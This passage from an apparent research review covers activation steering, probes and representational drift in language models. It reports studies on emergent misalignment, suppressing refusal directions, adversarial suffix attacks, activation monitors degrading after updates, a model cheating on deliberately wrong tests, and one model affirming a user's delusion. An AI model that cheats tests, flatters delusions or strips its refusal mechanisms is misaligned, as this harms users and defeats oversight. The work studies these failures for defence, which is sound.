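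Some later work supports this view. Haseeb and Tahir (2026), in *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, trained three copies of a small Qwen model, one each on harmful medical advice, risky financial advice and dangerous sports tips. They ranked each copy's attention heads by how far each head pushed the activations towards the misalignment direction, and three heads were in the top five for all three copies. Replacing the top five heads' outputs with those from the original model cut the share of misaligned answers from 51 to 13 per cent in the financial copy, and by less in the other two. These figures come from only nine prompts.

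The shared structure may exist before the harmful training. In *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, Nadaf (2026) took a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model without such training and compared its activations on identical responses when the prompt described the speaker as reckless or as cautious. The differences gave a four-dimensional subspace for each of four subjects, including medicine and code, and these subspaces overlapped far more than expected by chance. Adding the shared part to the model's activations made up to 45 per cent of its answers misaligned. Removing it throughout harmful training reduced misaligned answers from 27.7 per cent to zero, but also stopped the model from learning the narrow behaviour, so the misalignment may have been prevented only because the training failed. Cho and colleagues had proposed much the same explanation, that bad behaviour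 spreads because different kinds of harm are already close together in the model.

Context is one limit on the shared direction. Li and colleagues found that the directions from medical and financial advice had an average cosine similarity of 0.77 in one model, but those from medical advice and insecure code had a similarity of −0.04. The format of the examples seems to matter as much as their content. In another model, rewriting the medical examples as code gave a direction with a similarity of only 0.46 to the original.

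Removing a misalignment direction taken from a different model can make a model more misaligned. Li and colleagues tested a model trained on bad medical advice, which gave misaligned answers 4.5 per cent of the time. Removing its own misalignment direction reduced this to 1.3 per cent, but removing the insecure-code model's direction raised it to 15.3 per cent. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) also reports only limited evidence for stable internal signs of emergent misalignment, and finds that superficial features of the training data, such as response length, could change the results.

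A second limit is that "misaligned" covers several kinds of behaviour. In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) trained eight models on 13 harmful datasets and measured eight behaviours separately, including deception, discrimination and dangerous advice. They compared the resulting behaviour profiles with the usual single score, the share of misaligned answers to eight standard questions. The score left 40.5 per cent of the variation in the profiles unexplained. If every model had moved along one common direction with the same effects, differing only in how far it moved, the score should have predicted nearly the whole profile.

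This does not rule out a single direction within each model, because the same push could affect different behaviours in different models. But it makes a single score a poor check on whether a correction has worked for a particular value. The score explained more than three-quarters of the variation in abusive content and in hostility to people, but only 43 per cent in sycophancy and 28 per cent in deception, the behaviours that matter most to someone trying to make a model honest.

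## Representational drift in cortex and change after retraining

A steering vector that works in every context now could still fail later if the patterns it relies on change. In the cortex, patterns of neural activity change over days and weeks, even in animals whose behaviour stays the same. Neuroscientists call this representational drift.

### What counts as drift

Van der Veldt, van de Ven and colleagues (2025), in *Learning continually with representational drift*, define drift as a change in the neural patterns for a task without a change in performance on it. If performance improves or gets worse, the change is learning or forgetting. Drift also has to accumulate. If activity varies with attention or the excitability of cells and then returns to where it started, the variation is noise. Either drift or noise would make a second recording differ from the first, so researchers need many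 sessions over a long period to tell them apart.

The reversals that Lampinen and colleagues found during conversations are not drift in this sense, because the input changed and the model's weights did not.

### Recordings over weeks

In a 2017 study, Laura Driscoll and colleagues had mice run through a virtual maze and turn left or right according to a cue. The researchers imaged the same neurons in the posterior parietal cortex for weeks. Many neurons gained, lost or changed their responses while the mice kept performing well.

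In 2021, Carl Schoonover and colleagues found drift in the piriform cortex, which processes smells. A linear readout fitted to odour responses on the first day performed close to chance after 32 days. In *Stochastic Gradient Descent-Induced Drift of Representation in a Two-Layer Neural Network*, Pashakhanloo and Koulakov (2023) note that the patterns for familiar odours drifted more slowly.

The visual cortex shows similar drift. Yang, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Representational drift under spontaneous activity*, reanalysed recordings from mice that saw the same stimuli in several sessions. Between sessions, nearly half of the neurons active for a given stimulus changed, and the population's average responses to it were only weakly correlated.

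According to van der Veldt and colleagues, drift is fastest in the hippocampus and in association areas of the cortex, and slower in areas close to sensory input or motor output. Some codes hardly drift. In monkeys, neurons that respond to faces can keep their preferences for months, and bats that fly a fixed route have very stable maps of it.

### What stays the same

Yang and colleagues also measured how similar the patterns for different stimuli were to one another in each session, and then correlated these similarities between sessions. The correlation was about 0.4 and hardly depended on the time between sessions. The similarities therefore varied from session to session but did not move progressively further from their starting values.

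Michael Rule and colleagues found in 2020 that drift in the mouse parietal cortex interfered with a linear readout of the animal's position and movement much less than random changes of the same size would have. Part of the drift still steadily degraded a fixed readout. They calculated that small, continual adjustments to the readout's weights, which real synapses could make, would keep it accurate.

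Juan Gallego and colleagues (2020) recorded motor neurons in monkeys that repeated a reaching task for up to two years. They extracted the main patterns of activity that the neurons shared and aligned these patterns between sessions. A decoder fitted in one session could then read movements from sessions long afterwards. Some of the change they corrected for occurred because the electrodes picked up different neurons over time, so the study is better evidence for stable shared dynamics than for drift in single cells.

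### How much is really drift?

The strict definition assumes that the animal's inputs and behaviour are identical each time, but van der Veldt and colleagues acknowledge that they rarely are. For example, a mouse can score the same in a maze while running faster or paying less attention.

Mixed selectivity makes this problem worse. In the two-variable model, let the context c be the animal's alertness, which nobody measures. If the animal becomes less alert over several weeks and c moves from +1 to −1, the coding direction of v changes from A + G to A − G. This change would look like drift even if no connections between neurons had changed.

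Drift depends on experience as well as time, but the effect of experience is inconsistent. Drift in the hippocampus speeds up when animals return to the same environment more often, whereas familiarity slows drift in the piriform cortex. In songbirds, the activity of neurons that control a well-learned song can drift while the bird practises alone, but it hardly drifts during performances. Since no single rate of drift applies to the whole brain, a rate measured in one part of it can't be assumed to apply to an artificial network.

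### Why patterns can wander

Networks can drift because many sets of weights produce the same output. Pashakhanloo and Koulakov analysed the simplest case, a two-layer linear network. The first layer turns an input x into hidden activity h = Ux, and the second turns that into an output Wh. If U changes to Q⁻¹U and W changes to WQ, where Q is any rotation, the hidden activity and the readout rotate together and the output is still WUx.

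Each training update depends on the example the network has just seen, so the updates are noisy. Later updates correct any change that makes performance worse, but changes that only move the network from one perfect solution to another go uncorrected and add up to a random walk. In the two-layer network, this random walk rotates all the hidden patterns together and keeps the angles between them the same on average.

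A small example shows what this does to steering. Suppose that two hidden units have activations (3, 2) and the readout weights are (1, 0), so the output is 3. Adding the steering vector (1, 0) raises the output to 4. Further training then turns the hidden patterns and the readout by 90 degrees:

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden activations | (3, 2) | (−2, 3) |
| Readout weights | (1, 0) | (0, 1) |
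| Output | 3 | 3 |
| Output after adding the old vector (1, 0) | 4 | 3 |
| Output after adding the turned vector (0, 1) | 3 | 4 |

If retraining rotates the direction that represents a value by θ degrees, the old vector keeps cos θ of its effect, even if the network behaves exactly as before. That is 87 per cent at 30 degrees, 50 per cent at 60 and none at 90. Beyond 90 degrees, the old vector pushes the wrong way. An engineer who has recorded activations for the same inputs before and after retraining can estimate the rotation and apply it to the old vector, much as Gallego and colleagues aligned their recording sessions.

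Pure rotation doesn't fully explain the mouse data, because it would preserve the relations between patterns perfectly. The correlation in the visual cortex was only about 0.4, although noise in the recordings probably lowered it. The theory does predict slower drift for stimuli presented more often, as observed in the piriform cortex.

Pashakhanloo (2025), in *Contribution of task-irrelevant stimuli to drift of neural representations*, found that inputs a network has learned to ignore can also cause drift. In simulations that continued long after performance levelled off, the representations of relevant inputs rotated faster when the irrelevant part of the input varied more or varied along more dimensions.

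These studies train a network on one task, whereas animals and commercial models keep learning new ones. Si and Qin (2026), in *Continual-learning rules shape representational drift*, trained networks on sequences of tasks and measured how their activity on the first task changed. One network learned 18 cognitive tasks in turn, with stored examples from earlier tasks mixed into its training. Its accuracy was at least 0.95 in almost every test, but after 17 further tasks, the correlation between its old and new activity on the same trials had fallen to 0.59.

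In networks that classified images, Si and Qin could nearly stop the drift by penalising changes to important weights, but the networks then learned later tasks poorly. Penalising changes in the activity patterns also impaired later learning. An engineer could try to keep an old steering vector valid by holding a model's activations in place during training, but these results suggest that the model would then learn less.

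### Frozen weights and new versions

A deployed model with frozen weights does not drift. The same text produces the same activations months later, apart from tiny numerical differences. The activations change when someone fine-tunes the model, compresses it or replaces it with a new version.

Fine-tuning usually aims to change behaviour, so most of the changes it makes are learning in the strict sense, with some forgetting. The closest counterpart to drift is a change in the direction for a behaviour that the training did not change.

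Ruellan and Benavides-Prado (2026), in *Preserving Safety During Sequential Fine-Tuning*, measured the refusal direction after such training. They fine-tuned Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B in turn on writing code, summarising German texts and answering science questions. One condition used only these tasks. A second mixed in 500 safety examples, mostly refusals of harmful requests. A third used the same 500 examples but trained the model to match the original model's scores for each next word. The table shows the cosine between the original and final refusal directions, and how often the model complied with harmful requests, averaged over three task orders.

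| Training | Mistral: cosine | Mistral: compliance | Llama: cosine | Llama: compliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 52.1% | 1 | 5.8% |
| Tasks only | 0.737 | 69.6% | 0.891 | 38.3% |
| Tasks and safety examples | 0.718 | 1.0% | 0.827 | 1.2% |
| Tasks and matching the original model | 0.976 | 46.7% | 0.995 | 4.9% |

The third condition comes closest to drift, because compliance with harmful requests changed little. The refusal direction turned by only about 13 degrees in Mistral and 6 in Llama, so this condition did not show the large changes in code with stable behaviour that are seen in the cortex. But the models went through only three rounds of fine-tuning, and the training was designed to keep their outputs stable.

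The direction moved about as far in the models that became much safer as in those that became less safe. This complicates an earlier claim by Du, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *Anchoring Refusal Direction*, that fine-tuning makes models less safe partly by moving the refusal direction. They tracked the direction in three models through ten passes over the training data, and it moved most during the first pass. When they penalised changes in the activations along the original direction, the models stayed safer, though a strong penalty reduced the models' gains on the tasks. Holding the direction in place may therefore protect safety without being necessary for it.

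A direction can also lose its effect on behavior without moving. Suppressing the refusal direction in the original Llama removed 69 per cent of its refusals. After the model was trained with the safety examples, Ruellan and Benavides-Prado computed a new direction from it, and suppressing that direction removed only 6 per cent. Re-estimating the direction would not have restored control over refusal in that model, at least not by suppression.

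The method used to train a model to refuse also affects its refusal direction. In *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026) trained three base models with three methods. One used example answers, another added written reasoning about safety, and the last used pairs of preferred and rejected answers. Each method produced a refusal direction that differed from the base model's and from those produced by the other two methods. The direction produced by training with written reasoning differed most.

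### Whether old probes still work

A probe is a readout trained on a model's activations, for example to detect harmful requests. In *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, Tsatsos (2026) trained probes on four base models and applied them unchanged to two successors of each. One was the developer's chat model, and the other was trained on reasoning written by a stronger model, DeepSeek-R1.

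The direction from harmless to harmful prompts turned by 17 to 35 degrees. Directions for unrelated properties of the prompts turned by similar amounts in the reasoning models. Tsatsos measured accuracy as the chance that a probe scores a random harmful prompt above a random harmless one. This accuracy started between 0.88 and 0.93 and changed by −0.01 to +0.03.

That measure depends only on the order of the scores. A monitor also needs a threshold, and thresholds transferred less well. On a second set of prompts, the probes wrongly flagged 29 to 42 per cent of harmless but dangerous-sounding requests in the base models, and 38 to 68 per cent in the reasoning models.

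*Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* (Duan, 2026) reports less reassuring results. Duan trained probes on two chat models, froze the probes, and tested them after 12 kinds of model update, running 2,520 tests in all. A clear drop meant a loss of at least 0.05 on the same accuracy measure.

| Update | Tests with a clear drop |
|---|---|
| Compression by storing numbers less precisely (three kinds) | 1–3% |
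| Fine-tuning with a small set of added weights | 43% |
| The same fine-tuning on an already compressed model | 54% |

The type of probe mattered as much as the update. Across all updates, probes for private information showed a clear drop in 57 per cent of tests and probes for harmful requests in 36 per cent, compared with 8 per cent for a probe that distinguished unsafe requests from safe ones that resemble them. This last probe used prompts from XSTest, as did Tsatsos's main test, so the two studies agree more than they seem to. The good results on XSTest may not extend to other safety properties.

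The information usually survived. Probes retrained on the updated models recovered a median of 98 per cent of the lost accuracy. Duan also ran the same unlabelled prompts through the old and new models and fitted a map from the new activations to the old ones. With this map, the old probe recovered at least half of its lost accuracy, or became usable again, in all 111 cases that needed repair. This suggests the patterns had moved rather than disappeared. The method resembles the alignment of motor activity in monkeys. Duan did not test whether such a map can transfer a steering vector from one version to the next.

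### Whether old steering vectors still work

A steering vector can fail even where a probe succeeds, because steering depends on how later layers respond. If the direction they respond to rotated by the angles Tsatsos measured and the response stayed equally strong, an old vector would keep 82 to 96 per cent of its effect. But that direction need not rotate with the coding direction.

Du, Li and colleagues (2025), in *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, tested interventions on base models and on versions their developers had trained further. The truth direction was very similar before and after this training, and the base model's direction worked in the later model. The refusal direction changed. The base model's refusal direction had only a limited effect on the later model, although the later model's direction worked in the base model. One explanation is that further training builds on an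 existing representation of truth but creates much of the mechanism for refusal.

Once a model has learned to refuse, its refusal direction seems to survive later specialisation better. In *Restoring General and Improving Domain-Specific Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs Without Retraining*, Chhabra, Zhu and colleagues (2026) took a Llama 2 chat model that others had fine-tuned on medical text and edited the weights of one layer to amplify the model's activity along a refusal direction. They then attacked the model by adding optimised strings of characters to harmful requests. The attack succeeded 31 per cent of the time without the edit, 25 per cent with the medical model's own refusal direction, and 4 per cent with the original chat model's.

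That result depended on the layer where the direction was applied. The original direction worked best at the layer where the medical model's refusal direction was now clearest. When the original direction was applied at the layer it came from, the attack still succeeded 20 per cent of the time. An engineer who reuses a direction at its original layer could wrongly conclude that it has stopped working.

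Steering vectors for skills transfer only partly between models. *Small Vectors, Big Effects* (2025) trained steering vectors to improve models at mathematics and then swapped them between related models. In the reported cases, base models gained 28 to 74 per cent as much from a related model's vectors as from their own.

A steering vector written permanently into the weights can also lose its effect. *Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?* (2026) reports that the steered behaviour could largely revert after fine-tuning while the edit remained almost intact in the weights. The original behaviour must have returned by some other route, so the edit's presence does not show that it still works.

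### When to re-estimate a vector

Frozen models do not drift, so checks should be scheduled after changes to the model rather than at fixed intervals. Duan recommends checking probes after every fine-tuning and spot-checking them after compression. The same schedule is sensible for steering vectors, which should be tested for their effect on behaviour, using new prompts at several layers and strengths. Measuring the angle between the old and new directions is a poor substitute for this test, because the angle did not predict the accuracy of Tsatsos's probes or the safety of Ruellan and Benavides-Prado's models.

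If the old vector has weakened, computing a new difference of means takes only a few hundred examples. Du, Fan and colleagues found movement early in fine-tuning, which is a reason to check the vector after the first pass through the data in a long run, as well as at the end.

This evidence does not show how quickly a vector for honesty or another value loses its effect over a series of releases. The steering tests compare one version with another, mostly for truth, refusal or mathematics, and all use open models much smaller than the leading commercial ones. Nadaf's experiment did not show how far the persona subspace moved during harmful training.

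## Steering with a gate or a variable strength

A gate uses a single steering vector and adds it only for certain inputs. It is needed when two contexts share a direction and only one should be steered. Other methods vary how much of the vector they add depending on the input.

### Why one strength may not suit every input

Suppose we measure honesty by projecting an activation onto an honesty direction of length 1. The model answers well when the score is between 2 and 4. Below 2 it flatters the user, and above 4 it is needlessly blunt. The table shows the scores for three requests under different kinds of steering.

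| Request | No steering | Fixed: add 2 | Gate: add 4 if the score is below 2 | Floor: raise the score to 2 if it is lower |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Review a weak poem | −1 | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| Say when a train leaves | 3 | 5 | 3 | 3 |
| Review a decent essay | 1.5 | 3.5 | 5.5 | 2 |

A fixed push of 2 is too weak for the poem, which needs between 3 and 5, and too strong for the train, which needs between −1 and 1. These ranges don't overlap, so no fixed push works for both. The gate corrects both by applying a larger push to the poem and none to the train, but it overshoots on the essay, which starts just below the threshold. The floor works for all three because it adds only what each one is missing.

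### A gate that reads the prompt

Lee, Padhi and colleagues introduced conditional activation steering, or CAST, in *Programming Refusal with Conditional Activation Steering* (2024). It uses two vectors. The behaviour vector v is an ordinary steering vector, for example for refusal. The condition vector c represents the kind of prompt that should trigger it. The rule is

h → h + f·αv

where f is 1 if the cosine between h and its projection onto c exceeds a threshold θ, and 0 otherwise. The model processes the prompt up to a chosen layer, the gate computes the cosine there, and if the prompt passes the test, the method adds αv for the rest of the response. Lee and colleagues also apply a squashing function to the projection. Without it, the cosine is just the size of the cosine between h and c, ignoring its sign.

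A search over training prompts determines the layer, the threshold and whether the cosine must be above or below it, so the threshold is fitted to those prompts and has no meaning of its own. In Hermes 2 Pro, for example, the gate for harmful prompts opened when the cosine at layer 7 was below 0.048.

For this gate, the researchers used 4,050 machine-written harmful prompts and the same number of harmless instructions. They then tested seven models on 450 new harmful prompts and 500 new harmless ones. The table gives refusal rates for three of the models.

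| Model | Harmful, no steering | Harmful, CAST | Harmless, no steering | Harmless, CAST |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 1.5 Chat | 45.8% | 90.7% | 0.0% | 2.2% |
| OLMo SFT | 53.1% | 86.2% | 5.2% | 6.0% |
| Hermes 2 Pro | 19.3% | 83.3% | 1.0% | 2.4% |

Without the gate, the same refusal vector also made all seven models refuse harmless prompts more often. With the gate, refusals of harmless prompts rose by about 1 to 2 percentage points in these three models. These figures don't measure the quality of the answers the models still gave.

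The harmful and harmless prompts came from different collections, so the gate may have partly learned to tell the collections apart by style. In a second experiment, which reduced this problem, the researchers rewrote each of 1,300 ordinary instructions to involve hate speech, sexual content, crime planning, legal opinions or health advice. Gates could still add refusals for a chosen category, but they worked less well for categories close in meaning to the others. For example, restricting a model to legal questions was harder than restricting it to hate speech, which is more distinctive.

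### The smallest push that is enough

Jin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Value Alignment in Large Language Models through Controlled Value Vector Activation*, applied a gate to Schwartz's ten values. For each value they train a linear classifier that gives the probability that an activation expresses it:

P(h) = sigmoid(w·h + b)

The sigmoid function turns any number into a probability. The steering vector is v = w/|w|. A separate text classifier serves as the gate, reading the prompt and deciding whether it has anything to do with values. If it does, and P(h) is below a target P₀, the method adds εv with the smallest ε that reaches the target:

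ε = (logit(P₀) − w·h − b) / |w|

Here logit is the inverse of the sigmoid. If we write τ for (logit(P₀) − b)/|w|, this simplifies to ε = τ − v·h, so the method is a gated floor at τ. If |w| is 2, b is −1 and P₀ is 0.95, the floor is at 1.97, almost the same as in the honesty example.

The researchers tested the method on Llama 2 7B with questions that asked the model to choose between an action that fits a value and one that doesn't. Three people judged a sample of the answers and found that the model put the target value first in 79 to 87 per cent of cases, compared with 47 to 52 per cent for a fixed difference-of-means vector. They rated at least 99 per cent as fluent, compared with about 86 per cent for the fixed vector. This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the gate or the variable strength, because the new method also builds its vectors differently.

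General ability provides a cleaner comparison. On four subjects from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, the unsteered model scored 47.6 per cent. The method scored 27.2 per cent without its gate, barely above the 25 per cent expected from guessing, and 45.5 per cent with it. The gate therefore prevented about 90 per cent of the loss. Without it, a push that is minimal by the classifier's standard can still do great damage, at least when applied at many layers. The researchers counted all four subjects as unrelated to the ten values, but one was business ethics, where a developer might well want benevolence to influence answers.

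### A floor along a persona direction

Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, use a floor with no separate gate. They asked models to play 275 characters, such as a consultant, a bard or a ghost. The Assistant axis is the model's average activation when it answers as itself minus its average when it fully plays a character. Their method, activation capping, changes the activation only when its projection onto this axis v falls below a threshold τ:

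h → h − v·min(v·h − τ, 0)

If the projection is above τ, the minimum is 0 and nothing changes. If τ is 2 and the projection is −1, the minimum is −3, so the formula adds 3v and brings the projection up to 2.

The method addresses drift during conversations. In simulated chats of up to 15 turns, models stayed near the Assistant end of the axis while helping with code or writing, but moved away from it in therapy-like conversations and discussions of AI consciousness. In one such discussion, Qwen3 32B told a user whose family was worried, "You're not losing touch with reality." When the researchers replayed the user's messages with capping, the model hedged instead of encouraging the delusion.

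Lu and colleagues also tested capping on 1,100 prompts that told the model to play a character likely to give harmful answers. They set τ at the 25th percentile of the projections in their recordings, and capped 8 of the 64 layers in Qwen and 16 of the 80 in Llama 3.3 70B. Harmful responses fell by nearly 60 per cent, with no loss on tests of instruction-following, general knowledge, mathematics and emotional intelligence. These figures may be slightly optimistic, because the researchers chose the settings using the same tests. The threshold was close to the average projection for ordinary Assistant responses, so capping probably nudges many normal answers too.

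Meek, Cox and colleagues compared capping with a fixed push along the same direction at the same layer in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Realistic Scenarios Through Representation Engineering* (2026). They gave Qwen3.5-27B programming tasks with deliberately wrong tests, so it could pass them only by cheating. The direction pointed towards cheating, so the cap was an upper limit on the projection and the fixed push was negative. To test the model's ability, they also gave it the original tasks with correct tests. Each figure below comes from 60 runs.

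| Steering | Cheated on impossible tasks | Solved original tasks |
|---|---|---|
| None | 27% | 75% |
| Cap at −8 | 3% | 77% |
| Cap at −12 | 0% | 72% |
| Fixed push of −2 | 3% | 72% |
| Fixed push of −6 | 0% | 77% |

The fixed push did as well as the cap, with differences in ability within the noise, even though Meek and colleagues argue that capping should be safer because it disturbs fewer activations. The best trade-off came from a fixed push along a different vector, found by optimisation. It eliminated cheating, and the model solved 82 per cent of the original tasks.

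### A strength learned from examples

A gate can also open partway. Ferrando de las Morenas, Suau and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamically Scaled Activation Steering*, multiply the push at each token by the probability, according to a logistic readout, that the token resembles unwanted text. For a steering vector v this gives

h → h + g(h)·λv

where g(h) is the probability and λ the maximum strength. They report that this reduced toxic output with less loss of general performance than CAST. There are several other variants. According to *ALTSTEER* (2026), AdaSteer adjusts the strength using both a harmfulness and a refusal direction, and SafeSwitch steers towards refusal only when a probe detects a need for it.

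Hsu, Beaglehole and colleagues (2026), in *Contextual Linear Activation Steering of Language Models*, learn the strength directly. Their rule is

h → h + (c·h + c₀)·d

where d is a fixed steering vector of length 1, c is a "sensing vector" and c₀ is a constant. Each layer has its own d, c and c₀. Training leaves the model and d unchanged and adjusts c and c₀ to make the model more likely to produce a few example answers, usually ten. If c is zero, the strength is fixed at c₀. In the honesty example, a strength of 3 minus the score would bring all three requests to exactly 3.

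Hsu and colleagues compared the methods on 11 tasks, with 50 test prompts for each. The tasks included step-by-step mathematics, translation and refusing unsafe requests. The table shows average scores when all three methods used the same difference-of-means vectors.

| Model | Fixed strength | Soft gate | Learned strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 46.8 | 48.1 | 58.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 69.0 | 67.7 | 82.2 |
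| Llama-3.1-8B | 75.9 | 73.8 | 77.5 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 74.6 | 73.7 | 87.2 |

The soft gate, which comes from Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues, hardly helped. This does not necessarily contradict their results, because a gate is useful mainly when some prompts should be left unsteered, and these scores come from prompts where steering was always wanted.

A learned strength helped much more on some tasks than on others. With vectors from a more elaborate kind of probe, switching from a fixed to a learned strength raised the average score across the four models from 42 to 76 for step-by-step mathematics and from 58.5 to 79.5 for truthful question answering. A fixed strength already worked well for refusing unsafe requests and for making text more positive, and a learned strength hardly changed those scores (from 95 to 94.5 and from 86 to 87.5).

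Context may not explain all of the gain, because the learned method also sets a separate strength for each layer, while the fixed method in this comparison used one strength for all layers. The learned method also worked surprisingly well with random directions. In Qwen it scored 72.4 along a random direction, higher than fixed steering along the probe's vector (65.1), though in the other three models it scored lower than fixed steering. Much of the effect can therefore come from c, so success does not show that d represents the behaviour.

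To measure the harm to other abilities, Hsu and colleagues steered models towards one task and tested them on all 11. When they steered towards refusal or its suppression, the learned strength did about as well as the fixed one. Performance fell more on narrow, specialised tasks than on broad ones, so testing only general ability can miss the harm.

### Side effects that remain with a gate

In *SteeringSafety*, Siu, Crispino and colleagues (2026) measured a wider range of side effects, using 18 datasets. They steered three models to refuse less, to hallucinate less or to show less bias. They also tested reasoning, honesty, moral judgement, political views and social behaviours such as sycophancy and encouraging users to keep chatting. Three of the five steering methods add a vector, and the other two remove or reset the activation's component along a direction.

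Reasoning changed by less than 2 per cent on average. Social behaviours declined most, by up to 76 per cent. Suppressing refusal made moral judgements up to 26 per cent worse, though it had little effect on them in Qwen-2.5-7B. Steering against hallucination moved Llama-3.1-8B's political views to the right and Gemma-2-2B's to the left.

The researchers then compared three settings. The standard one rejected any combination of vector and strength that changed the model's predictions too much on ordinary prompts. The second dropped this filter, and the third replaced it with a gate like the one in CAST. Without the filter, steering against refusal and hallucination worked better but often had more than twice the side effects. For refusal, the gate kept the stronger effect and brought side effects back to near the standard level. For hallucination, the gated setting was usually the most effective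 of the three, with slightly more side effects than the standard one.

The gate worked worst for bias. The bias questions were too similar to the ordinary prompts used to calibrate the gate, so it opened too often. Even with the gate, steering against bias sharply reduced one model's ability to detect contradictions in a text. In Qwen, reducing one kind of bias could increase another. In Llama, gated steering against one kind of hallucination made the model less moral, more openly biased and more likely to answer harmful requests.

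A gate cannot remove a vector's side effects on prompts where it opens. If a vector that reduces hallucination also weakens refusal, the gate helps only by staying closed on harmful requests. It gives no protection when a harmful request also looks like a question the model might hallucinate on.

### When the gate misreads the input

A gate also repeats its detector's errors, which matter more when the target is rare. Suppose 10 requests in 1,000 are harmful, and a gate opens for 90 per cent of harmful requests and 5 per cent of harmless ones. It will open for 9 harmful requests and about 50 harmless ones, so roughly five in six of its interventions will be mistakes.

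The detector may also respond to something related to the target instead of the target itself. When Jin and colleagues asked GPT-4o for examples of the value "security", the positive examples were full of words like "digital" and "financial", which the negative ones lacked. A classifier trained on them could have learned the topic instead of the value, so the researchers rewrote the examples in matched pairs. The Assistant axis has a similar limitation. Lu and colleagues found that angels and demons were about equally far from the Assistant, although playing a demon led to more harmful answers, so a cap on this axis would correct both by about the same amount.

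A detector can fail when the language changes, even if the steering direction still works. Yoo, Rozen and Harris (2026), in *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space*, computed the Assistant axis of Qwen3-32B in 31 languages. The cosine with the English axis ranged from 0.38 for Swahili to 0.91 for Spanish. Repeated estimates of the same axis had a cosine of 0.97 in English and 0.89 in Swahili, so correcting for sampling noise would raise the cosine between the Swahili and English axes only to about 0.41.

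They then checked the threshold that Lu and colleagues' method sets from English text. The model's average activation in its normal Assistant role was above the threshold in English and below it in all 30 other languages. The cap would therefore tend to steer ordinary answers in those languages, most strongly in those with the least text online.

Yet the English axis remained useful for steering. In nine languages, Yoo and colleagues used a prompt that makes the model play a harmful character. Strong steering towards the Assistant reduced harmful answers from 51 to 23 per cent, and at high strengths the English axis worked about as well as each language's own axis. At weaker strengths, and when steering away from the Assistant, the significant differences between the two were only about 2 percentage points. An engineer could therefore keep the English vector for these languages but would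 need to set a new threshold for each. Meek and colleagues also had to choose new thresholds and strengths, using 91 examples, when they moved from programming to ordinary questions.

Even with a perfect detector, a gate cannot make a vector useful again once its effect has reversed, as happened with the "yes" vector in Gemma after the conversation about chakras. If adding v raises honesty by 1 before a conversation and lowers it by 1 afterwards, the gate can prevent the harm by closing, but it cannot restore the benefit. A floor could make the answers less honest, because it would keep adding v until the score reached τ, and the score would then look right.

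A learned strength is more flexible because it can be negative. Hsu and colleagues used one vector to make one part of a response more positive and another part more negative. Their method could in principle handle a reversal if the sensing vector distinguishes the two situations and the training examples include both. But if the direction that matters in the new context is perpendicular to d, changing the strength will not help, because a small push along d has no effect there in either direction.

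## Steering whose direction changes with the input

Other methods choose a new direction for each input instead of adjusting the strength of one vector. The effect of a small push depends on the input, as *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* (2026) also notes, so the best direction may differ between inputs.

### Two clusters with perpendicular directions

Suppose a model's dishonest answers form two equally common clusters, flattering reviews centred at (1, 0) and false statements of fact centred at (10, 0). The honest versions are centred at (3, 0) and (10, 2). Making the reviews honest then takes a push of (2, 0), while making the factual statements honest takes a perpendicular push of (0, 2). The difference between the overall honest and dishonest means is (1, 1).

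| Start | Honest centre | After adding (1, 1) | After adding (2, 2) | After adding the cluster's own direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reviews (1, 0) | (3, 0) | (2, 1) | (3, 2) | (3, 0) |
| Facts (10, 0) | (10, 2) | (11, 1) | (12, 2) | (10, 2) |

The average vector moves answers only half the needed distance in each cluster. Doubling it covers the full distance, but also moves every answer by 2 along an axis where it should not have moved. The fixed vector works as well as the separate ones if that extra movement has no effect on the later layers. If it has a side effect, such as making the model curt, separate directions are better.

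Directions that change with the input also help when the examples are unevenly split between reviews and facts. If 90 per cent of them are reviews, the difference of means is (1.8, 0.2). Moving the facts by the necessary 2 then takes ten times that vector, which moves the reviews by 18 when they also need only 2.

But choosing a direction can go wrong. Steering a false statement with the direction for reviews produces no progress, whereas the average vector, scaled to the same length of 2, produces 1.41 units of progress in either cluster. Choosing a direction therefore produces more progress on average only if the choice is right more than 71 per cent of the time.

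### Picking a direction from a set

In *IDEEA*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) build a set of directions like these inside individual attention heads. They start with activations from examples that show the target behaviour (positive) and examples that violate it (negative). In each head they use, they sort both groups into the same number of clusters, between two and six, with a standard algorithm. They then pair each negative cluster with one positive cluster and take the difference between the two centres as a direction.

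The method keeps the pairing whose directions have the highest average cosine with one another. In the example, pairing reviews with reviews and facts with facts gives a cosine of 0. The opposite pairing gives the directions (9, 2) and (−7, 0), whose cosine is −0.98, so the method rejects it.

While the model generates text, one version of the method finds the cluster centre nearest to the current activation and adds that cluster's direction. Another version, called min-perp, adds the direction closest to the activation, to change the activation's meaning as little as possible. The two rules can give different directions. For a false statement at (10, 0), the nearest-cluster rule gives the correct direction, (0, 2), but min-perp gives (2, 0), the direction for reviews.

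Wang and colleagues tested both rules on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. The score is the share of true answers multiplied by the share of informative ones, since a model could otherwise score perfectly by answering every question with "I have no comment". Averaged over six models, min-perp raised the score by 34 per cent relative to the unsteered model, and nearest-cluster raised it by 29 per cent. A fixed difference of means raised it by 16 per cent when added in selected heads and by 11 per cent when added at one layer. SEA, which applies the same projections to every activation, raised it by 17 per cent.

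Much of min-perp's lead comes from the smallest model, Gemma 2 2B, where it raised the score from 0.279 to 0.572. In the other five models, min-perp gained about 20 per cent on average and SEA gained about 21 per cent. The fixed vectors in selected heads did better than min-perp in Mistral 7B and Gemma 2 9B.

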